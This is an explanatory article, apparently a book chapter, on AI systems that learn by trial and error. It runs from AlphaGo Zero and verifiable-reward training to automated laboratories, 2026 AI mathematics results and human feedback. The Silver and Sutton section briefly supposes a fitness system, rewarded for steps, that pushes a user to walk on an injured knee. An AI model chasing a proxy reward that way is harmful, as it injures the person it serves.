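An AI system can learn from its own attempts when a checker tests the results directly instead of comparing them with human text. Board games gave the clearest early demonstration. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which became the world's strongest Go player without studying any human games.

### Playing against itself

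The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had begun by imitating moves from games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of Go, and improved by self-play:

1. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, p, and a number between −1 and 1, v, that predicts who will win.
2. A search program uses these outputs to explore about 1,600 possible continuations. It produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
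3. The program picks a move from π, and the same network then plays the other side. At the end of the game, the rules give a result, z, of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training brings v closer to z and p closer to π, and the improved network plays the next games.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p

After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one but lost to it.

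Fixed rules let a computer generate unlimited valid games, and the scoring rule judged each result correctly with almost no computation. The opponent was also always as strong as the learner, so the learner won about half the games at every stage. A beginner who only played a champion would lose every game and couldn't tell from the results which moves were better.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and within hours it overtook the leading chess program of the time. People still supplied the rules. A later program, MuZero, searched for moves using learned predictions of their effects instead of the rules, but it practised in software that enforced the rules.

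### Rewards that a program can check

Most tasks have no opponent or final score, so developers train language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. The company had its pretrained model write several attempts at each problem, then rewarded it for correct final answers and for using a simple layout that separated the reasoning from the answer. The model saw no worked solutions at this stage.

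Training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, the strength of the push towards it or away from it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 attempts are wrong, A is 0 for all of them and the model learns nothing from that problem.

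The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it rechecked its steps and tried other approaches more often.

R1-Zero still depended heavily on people. Its base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and people wrote the problems and answers used in its trial-and-error training. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data included answers by OpenAI's models, so the model may have seen some examples of step-by-step reasoning there. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of readable examples and rewards based on human preferences.

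Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, also removed the human-written problems. One model both sets the problems and solves them, and all of them concern short programs in the Python language. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. If s is the share of attempts that solve a problem, the reward for having set it is

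1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and zero if s is exactly 0 or 1

A problem therefore earns no reward if the model never solves it or always solves it. The best problems are hard but solvable, and they serve the same purpose as an equally strong opponent in Go.

"Absolute Zero" describes a system that learns by setting and solving its own coding problems. The researchers gave it one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Starting from a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, this practice raised the average score on maths tests from 23.9% to 39.1% and on coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. The combined average was slightly higher than that of similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. However, the "zero" refers only to this last stage of training, because Qwen2.5 had already learned from trillions of tokens, including a great deal of Python.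 The practice probably built on that earlier training, since larger starting models gained more (13.2 points with 14 billion weights, against 5.7 with 3 billion).

### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model anything new. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

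In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them either one attempt at each problem or many. Many attempts can reveal solutions that a model rarely produces, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and did not give it new ones.

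An experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues supports this view for at least one family of models. They rewarded a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 at random, and its score on a standard maths test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other developers. Much of the research on checkable rewards, including Absolute Zero, used Qwen models, so its results may not apply to other models.

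Researchers at Nvidia responded to the Tsinghua result by training a small model for much longer, with more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The model then solved some logic puzzles that its original version had failed on every attempt. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University controlled exactly what their models saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then extended the models' abilities, but mainly to problems slightly harder than those they could already solve. It carried a skill into a new setting only if pretraining had included a little of that setting.

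These results fit together if reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretraining in steps, but works poorly where pretraining has left nothing to build on. The distinction between old and new abilities also matters much less in practice for long tasks, because a model that becomes more reliable at steps it can already do may finish tasks it would otherwise almost never finish. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right half the time will complete the proof about once in 10^30 attempts. If training raises the chance to 95% per decision, it will succeed about once in 170 attempts.

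### The argument for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI as a whole should move toward learning by trial and error. Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. That data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that are yet to be discovered. They also argue that any fixed method of producing synthetic data will fall behind as the system improves, so the data has to come from the system's own actions and their results.

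AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that depend on what an expert thinks of an action before anyone has seen its effects. An expert may judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a better test is whether someone who eats the cake enjoys it. They compare today's models to a system trained on the beliefs of 5,000 years ago. That system might explain physical events by the actions of spirits, and it would need observations and experiments to discover that those beliefs were wrong.

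Their claim about the limits of human data is plausible for data that can still improve a strong model, though published training sets remain far smaller than the estimated 300 trillion usable tokens. They overstate how much human judgement limits a system. People can often recognise a good proof or design that they could not have produced, so a system trained on their judgements can still surpass them, but it stops improving where they undervalue the better answer.

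In practice, successes may also be too rare to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. A program that plays Go at random against itself still wins half its games, but one that writes random symbols will almost never prove a theorem. Pretraining on human text solves this problem for language models by making the first successes likely enough to learn from. Silver and Sutton accept that human data has reduced the need for exploration, but they regard the resulting neglect of exploration as a loss.

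Feedback from the physical world is also slow and expensive. At a forum in Heidelberg in September 2025, the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer pointed out that reinforcement learning suits settings where experiments are fast and nearly free. Thea Klæboe Årrestad, who works at the CERN particle physics laboratory, gave an example of what can go wrong. A system learning to steer the proton beam of the Large Hadron Collider could melt the beam pipe with one mistake. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports that Silver agreed the method belongs where mistakes are small. In the 2025 essay, he and Sutton had already suggested that the time physical trials take might act as a brake on AI self-improvement. (Automated laboratories can shorten some of these delays.)

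Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Silver and Sutton propose that a user state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would later adjust the reward based on how satisfied the user is. Without that correction, a system rewarded for steps might encourage someone to walk on an injured knee. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a good match with what people want. Under their plan, AI would need far fewer human examples but would still need living people to set its goals.

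In June 2025, Sutton predicted that superintelligent agents would take several decades because most existing algorithms could not keep learning, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He also expected people to look back on large language models as a passing fixation. The following year, general-purpose large language models began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

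### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about one in eleven led to a published result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most powerful mode, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

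*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were listed as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter all lie in a strip where a quantity called the real part is between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver at each edge, which gets narrower further along the strip. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which excludes a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8).

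Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture concerns waves that come to a focus and implies that extreme focusing can last only a very short time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, which follow from local smoothing. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"; 杨, 2026) describes the key step as a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a computer-checked version the next day.

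The same announcement included a result that contradicted the existing literature. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is a basic problem in computer science. According to the exponential time hypothesis, the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. As 杨 describes, researchers had long believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had drawn conclusions from it. OpenAI's system proved it false, and a proof checker confirmed the argument.

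None of these proofs was in the archive, though some of the ideas behind them were. According to Leech and colleagues, the manuscript on the zeta function introduces a new technique for counting primes but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In May 2026, another OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them. The models were therefore drawing heavily on earlier mathematicians, but their results are no less new for that, since people also make discoveries by recombining old ideas.

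### What people supplied

The problems came from people. Experts considered the questions behind Sogge's conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis important, and the literature often records which methods had failed. People at OpenAI decided which of these questions to give the model. OpenAI's choice of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is disputed. Before the October release, the company announced that its model had proved that these equations can break down by predicting infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this, Scientific American reports.

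People also built the tools for checking proofs. In the programming language Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if one fails. Writing a research proof in Lean from nothing would take a huge amount of work, so mathematicians have spent years building Mathlib, a shared library of well over 200,000 theorems. The formal statement of the zeta result is only nine lines long because Mathlib already defines the zeta function.

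Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. If a definition is slightly wrong, a model could correctly prove a different theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet compared all the formal statements with the original problems. They saw little room for such a mistake, though, in the nine lines about the zeta function.

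At that point, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. The rest depended on slower checks. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because one had a sign error that also invalidated the two that relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs. Even so, automatic checking had advanced quickly. In February, OpenAI had attempted ten research problems set by mathematicians, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

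People also helped less with the writing over time. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how people worked with the model in August to turn its arguments for ten results into manuscripts. By late October, the company was publishing proofs that the model had written itself. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Those experts help other people understand the results, but Lean had already accepted the local smoothing proof without their help.

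### Three different claims

The weakest claim about trial and error is that AI can use it to produce new knowledge. A stronger claim is that AI can do so without human examples, and the strongest is that it can do so without any human inheritance. The mathematics of 2026 establishes the weakest claim. It provides much less evidence about whether AI can do without human examples, because OpenAI announced the October results without explaining how it had trained the model. The table compares what five systems took from people.

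| System | Human text or examples in training | Source of the problems | What checks the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | The game itself | The rules of Go |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining text | People | Known answers and tests |
| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text | The model | Python |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 formal proofs, among other material | Mostly people | Lean |
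| OpenAI's model of October 2026 | Pretraining text; the rest undisclosed | People | Lean for 42% of results at first |

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but in a small world that people had defined completely. R1-Zero and Absolute Zero did without human examples only in the final stage of training. Some developers have found examples useful even in that stage. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as explaining that it combined reinforcement learning with a curated collection of high-quality solutions for the Gemini model that won a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that the examples were useful, but the model might have succeeded without them.

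No system in the table supports the claim about inheritance. Even AlphaGo Zero received the rules of a game that people invented, along with a learning method and a search program that people designed. The mathematical models inherited far more, including the concepts used to state the problems.

An AI system can depend on past human work without needing a continuing supply of it. A model with copies of Lean, Mathlib and the published literature could go on proving theorems if mathematicians stopped work tomorrow. It could also set its own problems, as Absolute Zero does in Python. Lean could still check whether each proof was valid, but not whether a theorem was deep or trivial. The model could judge a theorem partly by how many other results it helps to prove, which a computer can count. But if the aim is mathematics that people find illuminating, the model would still need evidence from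 people.

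## Can AI gather its own data about the physical world?

A computer can check a proof from its text alone, but confirming that a new compound conducts electricity requires making some and measuring it. Automated laboratories can now do much of this work. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience depends on something like these laboratories wherever a computer can't check the answer by itself.

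### The loop and the people around it

Suppose a laboratory is looking for the cheapest mixture of ingredients that does a certain job. It repeats six steps:

1. **Propose.** Software picks a batch of mixtures to try. People have set the goal and listed the available ingredients.
2. **Prepare.** Robots measure out and combine the ingredients, which people have bought, dissolved and loaded.
3. **Run.** An oven or incubator holds the samples at a set temperature for some hours.
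4. **Measure.** Instruments record a brightness, a weight or an x-ray pattern. People usually supply the reference samples that give these readings a scale.
5. **Interpret.** Software converts the readings into a result, such as the amount of product in each sample.
6. **Choose again.** The software uses the results to pick the next batch.

People also repair faults, and in some laboratories they approve each plan before the robots move.

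Many systems use a statistical rule for the last step. From the results so far, the software predicts a value μ for each untested mixture, with an uncertainty s. It then tests the mixture with the highest

μ + κs

where κ sets how strongly the software favours the unknown. If mixture A has a predicted yield of 3.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and mixture B has 2.8 with an uncertainty of 0.5, then with κ at 1 their scores are 3.1 and 3.3. The laboratory tests B, because it has more chance of being a large improvement. Newer systems leave the choice to a language model, which can also use what it learned about chemistry in pretraining.

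Few research systems complete the whole loop. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, found nine in its sample that did. Seven relied on a program or another mechanical check. A physical experiment provided outside confirmation for only one, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO that did not use a language model.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known self-driving laboratory is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which mixes powders, bakes them and uses x-rays to identify what has formed. It works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson's *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (2026). But it still needs people when a rack jams or a powder runs out. If this happens at night, a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.

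In November 2023, the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 targets. The targets came from computer predictions, and software trained on published papers suggested the first recipes. In a critique published a few months later, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues went through the products one by one and concluded that none was new.

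The critics objected mainly to how the A-Lab interpreted its x-ray data. A crystal scatters x-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the A-Lab's software compared each measured pattern with the one expected for the predicted compound. The predictions gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, similar elements often share positions at random, and this disordered version can produce almost the same pattern as the ordered one. The critics judged that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

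Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, accepted at the time that a person could have analysed the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later published a correction. The episode is a physical example of a biased verifier, because the software assumed the same ordered structures as the predictions it was testing. More experiments would have repeated the mistake, but the measurements were sound enough for the critics to find it.

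### Proteins without cells

Simpler measurements leave less room for this kind of error. When OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, they chose a protein that glows green, so its brightness indicates how much of it a reaction has made. Cell-free synthesis uses the protein-making machinery from broken-up bacteria in a liquid mixture instead of in living cells. The mixture has many ingredients that interact, so it is hard to predict which combination will be cheapest.

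*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed plates of up to 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejected any design the robots could not carry out. Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston ran the accepted designs and returned the results to GPT-5 as data files. The table shows the six rounds, which took six months.

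| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Altered stock solutions to make results more consistent |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 the internet, analysis tools and a recent paper |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
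| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Introduced a new way of scoring designs |

(The paper gives a total of 29,527 mixtures, slightly more than these rounds add up to. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000, on 580 plates instead of 480.)

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, because it cost about 23% less per litre and yielded 27% more protein. People measured this result by hand, in small tubes. Reactions in tubes get more oxygen than those in the robots' shallow wells, where the same mixture produced less than a tenth as much protein.

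It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in round 3, when people supplied a better DNA template, a better cell extract, new software tools and the paper describing the previous record, all at once. The paper had appeared only that August, so it contained the kind of recent human knowledge that a model's weights lack. But GPT-5 had proposed several of the ingredients behind that record before it saw the paper. A fair test would have needed a second series of experiments without the paper, but Smith and colleagues do not report one.

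Their account also describes two kinds of human help. Better robots could take over loading plates and refilling bottles without knowing any more biochemistry, but improving the stock solutions took knowledge. GPT-5's notes flagged very different yields from identical reactions, but Ginkgo's staff found the remedies, such as a more alkaline solution to stop one ingredient from settling out. A model might have suggested the same remedies from its training, but somebody still had to test them at the bench. OpenAI acknowledges that the work needed experienced operators and covered one protein in one kind of mixture.

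### A laboratory that sets itself up

Ginkgo's robots could run these experiments because engineers had already built and programmed a suitable production line. A new kind of experiment usually takes months of further engineering, much of it based on know-how specialists have never written down. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao et al., 2026) describes an attempt to have AI do this engineering too. The system, developed mainly at the University of Toronto, starts from a scientific goal, photographs of a room, the model numbers of its equipment and any existing software controls.

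The system first builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory. For each machine, it looks for an existing 3D model or, if it finds none, makes one from the manufacturer's documents and pictures. A camera on the robot's arm then shows where the simulation differs from the room, and the system corrects the simulation. It plans the robot's movements in the twin, where collisions don't damage real equipment.

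Simulation is accurate enough for carrying a plate across the room but not for pushing it into a tight slot, which can require sub-millimetre precision. For these movements, the system experiments with the real robot if the user approves. It lowers the plate until the force sensor detects contact, shifts it sideways, and continues when the resistance drops. One of the hardest tasks was opening the spring-loaded drawer of a chemical analyser designed for human hands. Once a movement works repeatedly, the system saves it as a short program that can run without the AI agent. The system learned by touch some of the practical knowledge that written records leave out.

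The main demonstration was a search for good conditions to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. The search covered 48 combinations of acidity and two ingredient ratios. The system mixed the ingredients with 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot, then moved, sealed and loaded a plate of 96 small wells in 19 robotic stages. The plate stayed at 60 °C for eight hours while an instrument measured its glow. The brightest well was among the most alkaline.

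Bai and colleagues state on the project's website that researchers set the goal, provided the starting information and approved the plan. The researchers could also stop the robots at any moment. The quantum-dot run was a single screen with conditions set in advance, so it was a much better test of whether the system could prepare and run an experiment than of whether it could learn from the results and choose the next experiment. In another part of the study, an agent worked out operating procedures on an existing chemistry platform under expert supervision.

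### What a test adds to a design

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published laboratory tests of proteins designed by its general-purpose model GPT-6.2. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that designs bound to all five chosen targets. The model wrote and ran code to design the three-dimensional shape of a small protein that might bind to each target. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences for these shapes and picked the most promising candidates.

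Of the 322 candidate proteins tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) ("OpenAI says GPT-6 can design protein structures independently, but its success rate in experiments still trails specialised models"). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different targets, and RFdiffusion also needed other programs to supply sequences and choose candidates. GPT-6.2 did better at altering proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 of 182 new versions still bound.

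A leading language model designed those 322 proteins, and specialised models ranked them as the best of a larger number, yet about nine in ten showed no binding. Only the experiment could reliably identify the 35 that did bind, and a developer could use its results, failures as well as successes, to train the next model. OpenAI's newest internal model scores 43.7% on a computer test of protein design, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but its designs still have to be tested in the laboratory.

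The design stage also relies on old experiments. People have spent more than fifty years measuring the structures of over 200,000 proteins, and the specialised models learned from those records. Claude uses these models too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving two of the company's models 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of processor time to run specialised design tools. The company included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not just repeat a published success.

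Some biology projects feed their results into another round of experiments. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that searched for aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and attach to a chosen molecule. Tests against several molecules at once showed that many strands were sticking to the wrong ones. The agents traced the problem to shared patterns in the raw sequencing data, then switched to other families of strands, which restored selectivity. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes GALILEO, a system that looks for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that could serve as drugs. Robots do the first screening, and people then confirm the results by hand.

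### Whose discovery was the enzyme?

An AI system can also make discoveries in measurements that people have collected but not fully examined. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, Anthropic credited about 950 Claude agents with finding an unusual enzyme system during a 21-hour search. The agents searched large DNA databases, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), and found a system centred on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A series of DNA repeats beside it resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

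Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the discovery autonomous and says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. His former team had reached what he called "essentially the same finding" in unpublished work, and had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

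Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that is right, the overlap may be a coincidence, since two teams looking for odd patterns in similar data can easily find the same one. The reply does not address Mestre's point about guidance, which a complete record of the instructions that staff gave the agents would help settle.

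Even on Anthropic's account, the agents were independent only in how they searched. People had collected the organisms, sequenced their DNA and built the databases, and earlier biologists had worked out how to recognise a gene for a reverse transcriptase. The search also did not establish what the system does, which is the most important question. Anthropic still described its function as unknown in early October, and finding out what an enzyme does takes experiments.

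### Why experiments are slower than self-play

AlphaGo Zero played about 1.6 million games a day. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tested about 160 mixtures a day, roughly 10,000 times fewer. The difference in feedback is even larger, because GPT-5 got a full set of results only six times in six months.

The chemistry accounts for little of that delay. Each reaction was meant to take 20 hours, so six rounds could in principle finish in five days if the laboratory ran all the plates in a round together. Most of the six months therefore went on other work, such as preparing hundreds of plates, waiting for machines and improving the process. More robots and better planning could reduce that time, but not the 20 hours needed for each reaction. Some questions take much longer to answer. A study of whether a drug prevents relapse within a year takes at least a year, however many laboratories work on it.

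Results from the physical world are also noisy, unlike the score of a Go game. Identical protein reactions at first varied by more than 40%. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of copies, so using four copies of each mixture halves it. At 40% variation, that leaves an uncertainty of 20%, which would hide most small improvements. After people changed the stock solutions, typical variation fell to 17% and the uncertainty to 8.5%. Without those changes, the laboratory would have needed about 22 copies of each mixture, and more than five times as many plates, to get the same precision.

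The cost of gathering data varies greatly between fields. At the price of the previous record, the ingredients for a 20-microlitre reaction cost about three cents, not counting plates, robots and staff. That is cheap for biology, which is one reason OpenAI could run so many reactions. Self-play needs only computing, and a failed game doesn't destroy anything.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between biomedicine and mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing. Biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. For example, a drug candidate that kills cancer cells in a dish may still fail in a patient for reasons that could not show up in the dish. An AI system may also have to keep track of a question for months. Zitnik expects AI to review hypotheses continually as results arrive, while scientists choose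 which experiments to pursue.

Knowledge learned from humans is more valuable when experiments are slow, because an AI can run fewer of them. AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves because it had millions of games in which to improve. GPT-5 designed its first 7,502 mixtures without seeing any examples, using only what it had learned from human writing, and so avoided most of the mixtures that would have made no protein. A laboratory without that knowledge would need many more trials to reach the same point.

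### Where robots get their experience

Laboratories need data about how substances behave, but robots in homes and factories need data about which movements of their own bodies will fold a shirt or open a jar. People filled the internet with text and pictures for decades, but they had no reason to record how much force a gripper should use.

Developers are now making up for this with recordings of people. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that one company has trained on more than a million hours of human video. Another group turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage of people doing tasks into more than 18,000 hours of training data. Its software translates the person's movements into ones a robot's body could make, inserts robot arms into the picture and filters out poor results. The extra hours contain no new human actions, much as rephrasing a web page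 produces more text but no new facts.

Preparing the video is also a large job. The company with a million hours of video raised its processing capacity from 14,000 to 440,000 hours a week, which cut the time needed to process a million hours from more than a year to a little over two weeks.

Human video shows a robot what success looks like, but human hands differ from grippers and a camera does not record force. Developers therefore also use demonstrations on the robot itself, usually with a person steering its arms by remote control. The group that converted the 1,900 hours combined the result with real robot demonstrations, and Lorica describes another system that learns from both kinds of video before adapting to a particular machine. Demonstrations fit the robot's body much better than human video does, but each hour takes a person at least an hour to produce.

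Robots can avoid this cost by collecting their own data. In an early example, published in 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had up to 14 robot arms practise picking up objects for two months. The arms made about 800,000 attempts and could check automatically whether the gripper was holding something. More recent systems usually start from human examples and improve on them through practice. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that training on a robot's own attempts, together with corrections from people, had more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

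Recording enough hours is no longer a great obstacle, since about 114 robots working day and night would record a million hours in a year. But an untrained robot in a kitchen would spend most of that time knocking things over, and it often can't tell whether it has done the job. A gripper can sense that it is holding a cup, but a robot can't judge whether a room is tidy without some idea of what people mean by tidy. Robots can practice cheaply in simulation, but simulation has the same weakness that the Toronto system had when it needed to push a plate into a slot. For now, robots get their first successes by learning from human recordings, as language models do from pretraining, and the robots' own practice then makes them more precise and reliable.

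### A laboratory without human knowledge

A laboratory that needed no human knowledge would have to do everything in the table below. The right-hand column gives the closest results from the systems above.

| Task | What systems have done so far |
|---|---|
| Decide what is worth finding out | People set the main goals in every case |
| Choose experiments towards a goal | GPT-5 did this for six rounds |
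| Learn to operate equipment | The Toronto system did, with manufacturers' documents and approval for physical trials |
| Notice and correct bad measurements | GPT-5 noticed the noise, and people corrected it |
| Interpret results and change course | The aptamer agents did; the A-Lab's software misidentified products |
| Supply, clean and repair the machines | People did most of this |

Much of this human help is either labour or existing knowledge. A laboratory with copies of the manuals, the scientific literature and the protein databases could keep using them if people stopped writing new ones, just as an AI model that does mathematics could keep using Lean. It could learn about nature from its own instruments and share the results with other machines. Its task would be easier than the A-Lab's in one respect, because it would only have to test whether a compound worked, not whether it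 was new to chemists.

It would be much harder for an AI to also do without inherited knowledge, and none of these systems comes close. GPT-5 could use brightness to measure success only because people had discovered the glowing protein, worked out how brightness relates to yield, and supplied a purified sample for comparison. The Toronto system learned to operate a plate reader that people had already invented.

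A laboratory that keeps what it inherited from people and needs no new advice from them is a more realistic possibility, but it also has not been tested over a long period. During GPT-5's six months of experiments, people changed the stock solutions, the DNA, the cell extract, the list of ingredients and the scoring.

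## What do AI developers still need people for?

Developers of language models ask people to judge things that no instrument can measure, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether a client would rather settle a lawsuit than fight it. They also pay specialists to set and grade professional work that no program can check. Some of this help is skill that a better model might not need, and some is information about what people want.

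### How ratings become a reward

People usually find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such choices into a reward. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

1. The language model wrote four to nine answers to the same request, and contractors ranked them.
2. OpenAI trained a second network, called a reward model, to score answers so that the ones people preferred scored higher.
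3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

For the second step, OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the person made. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so surprising choices change the scores more.

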